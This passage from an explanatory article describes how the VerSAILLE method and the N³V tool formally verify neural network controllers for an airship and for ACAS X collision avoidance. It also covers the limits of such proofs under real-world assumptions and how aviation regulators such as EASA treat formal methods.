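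The second system was an airship that had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew it for 30,000 steps without a crash. N³V then ran for 4.1 hours and found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, with concrete counterexamples in 72 regions. The proof required safety against every permitted sequence of gusts, but training used random gusts, so the dangerous sequences almost never occurred and the network never learned to handle them all.

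### Collision avoidance

The third system warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them whether to climb or descend. Its networks are a research implementation of ACAS X, a system that the FAA, the American aviation regulator, was developing. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, and there is a separate network for each previous advisory. A state is bad if two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope for this problem safe, so VerSAILLE could reuse their invariant.

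The analysis assumed an intruder in level flight and covered relative heights up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and conflicts 6 to 40 seconds away.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Hours | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
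| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

For each of the six unsafe networks, Teuber and colleagues traced a concrete flight that ends in a near collision. In one, the network's instruction to the pilot switches from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descending at that rate, and the aircraft come too close six seconds later. The number of regions depends on how each network divides up its inputs, so it does not measure how likely a collision is.

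The two positive results are narrow. They exclude the advisory "clear of conflict", so they don't cover cases where the network should give a warning but doesn't. They also assume the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

The largest network that the method verified over unbounded time had 270 ReLUs. In the experiments, the method mostly proved that trained controllers were unsafe, including one that had passed its tests.

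### What the proof takes for granted

The braking proof assumes that full braking decelerates the car at 5 metres per second squared. If a wet road reduced this to 3, the car could cross the line without stopping. At 121 metres from the line and 30 metres per second, the network would let the car coast for a second, as the proof permits. The car would then brake fully from 91 metres and cross the line at almost 19 metres per second. The proof is correct, but it applies only to a dry road. Similarly, the cruise-control proof does not apply if the car in front brakes, and a proof about the airship would not cover gusts stronger than those in the model.

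Even small sensor errors can break the guarantee. If the car is 119 metres from the line at 30 metres per second but the sensor reads 121, the network coasts. A second later the car has 89 metres left and needs 90 to stop. Subtracting 2 metres from every reading before the network receives it restores the proof for errors of up to 2 metres. A delay is harder to correct this way. The proof assumes a decision every second, and if the computer misses one, the car coasts for another 30 metres.

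The proof also assumes the network's arithmetic is exact, so rounding errors can invalidate it if the controller brakes at the last permitted moment. Without certificates like Marabou's, users have to trust N³V itself, which combines a network verifier, a propositional solver and an arithmetic solver.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities have begun to set out what they expect from learned components, and formal proof is a modest part of it. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint study of formal methods for learned components, using the example of a network that estimates how long a bearing will last. EASA's March 2024 guidance, which covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, lists formal methods as one possible source of evidence. EASA also asks for evidence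 about the training data, the tests and the system's use, so a proof about the network would be only part of an approval. In November 2025, EASA opened its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI for public comment.

The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, began joint work in 2019. Their planned standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers the process for developing and certifying products that contain AI. A VerSAILLE-style proof would need to be used as part of such a process, because someone has to show that the real aircraft behaves like the modeled one.

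### Systems without a known invariant

All three VerSAILLE experiments started from a known formula for the states from which safety is still possible. The formula for stopping distance comes from school physics, and earlier researchers had worked out the invariants for the airship and the aircraft. Nobody has a comparable formula for a walking robot or a car in city traffic.

One approach is to train a second network as the invariant. Its output should be positive in every starting state and negative in every bad one, and no step of the loop should take it from positive to negative. A verifier must then check these conditions. For systems that move continuously, Teuber and colleagues report that researchers had verified such functions only for very simple controllers with a single linear layer. They suggest, but have not tested, that Mosaic could help, since the conditions are again nonlinear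 questions about a network.

Convincing evidence would come from testing a program on systems that other people chose in advance and that have no known invariant. The program would propose an invariant and an envelope for each system, and an independent checker would confirm both before anyone verified the network. The results should also report how much of the useful state space each invariant covers, because a proof that covers only a robot standing still would be worthless. They should count failures too, because undecidability guarantees that any such program fails on some safe systems, and only trials can show whether those are systems that anyone wants to build.

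Teuber and colleagues give a different reason for not testing more systems themselves. They say the bottleneck is a shortage of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time.
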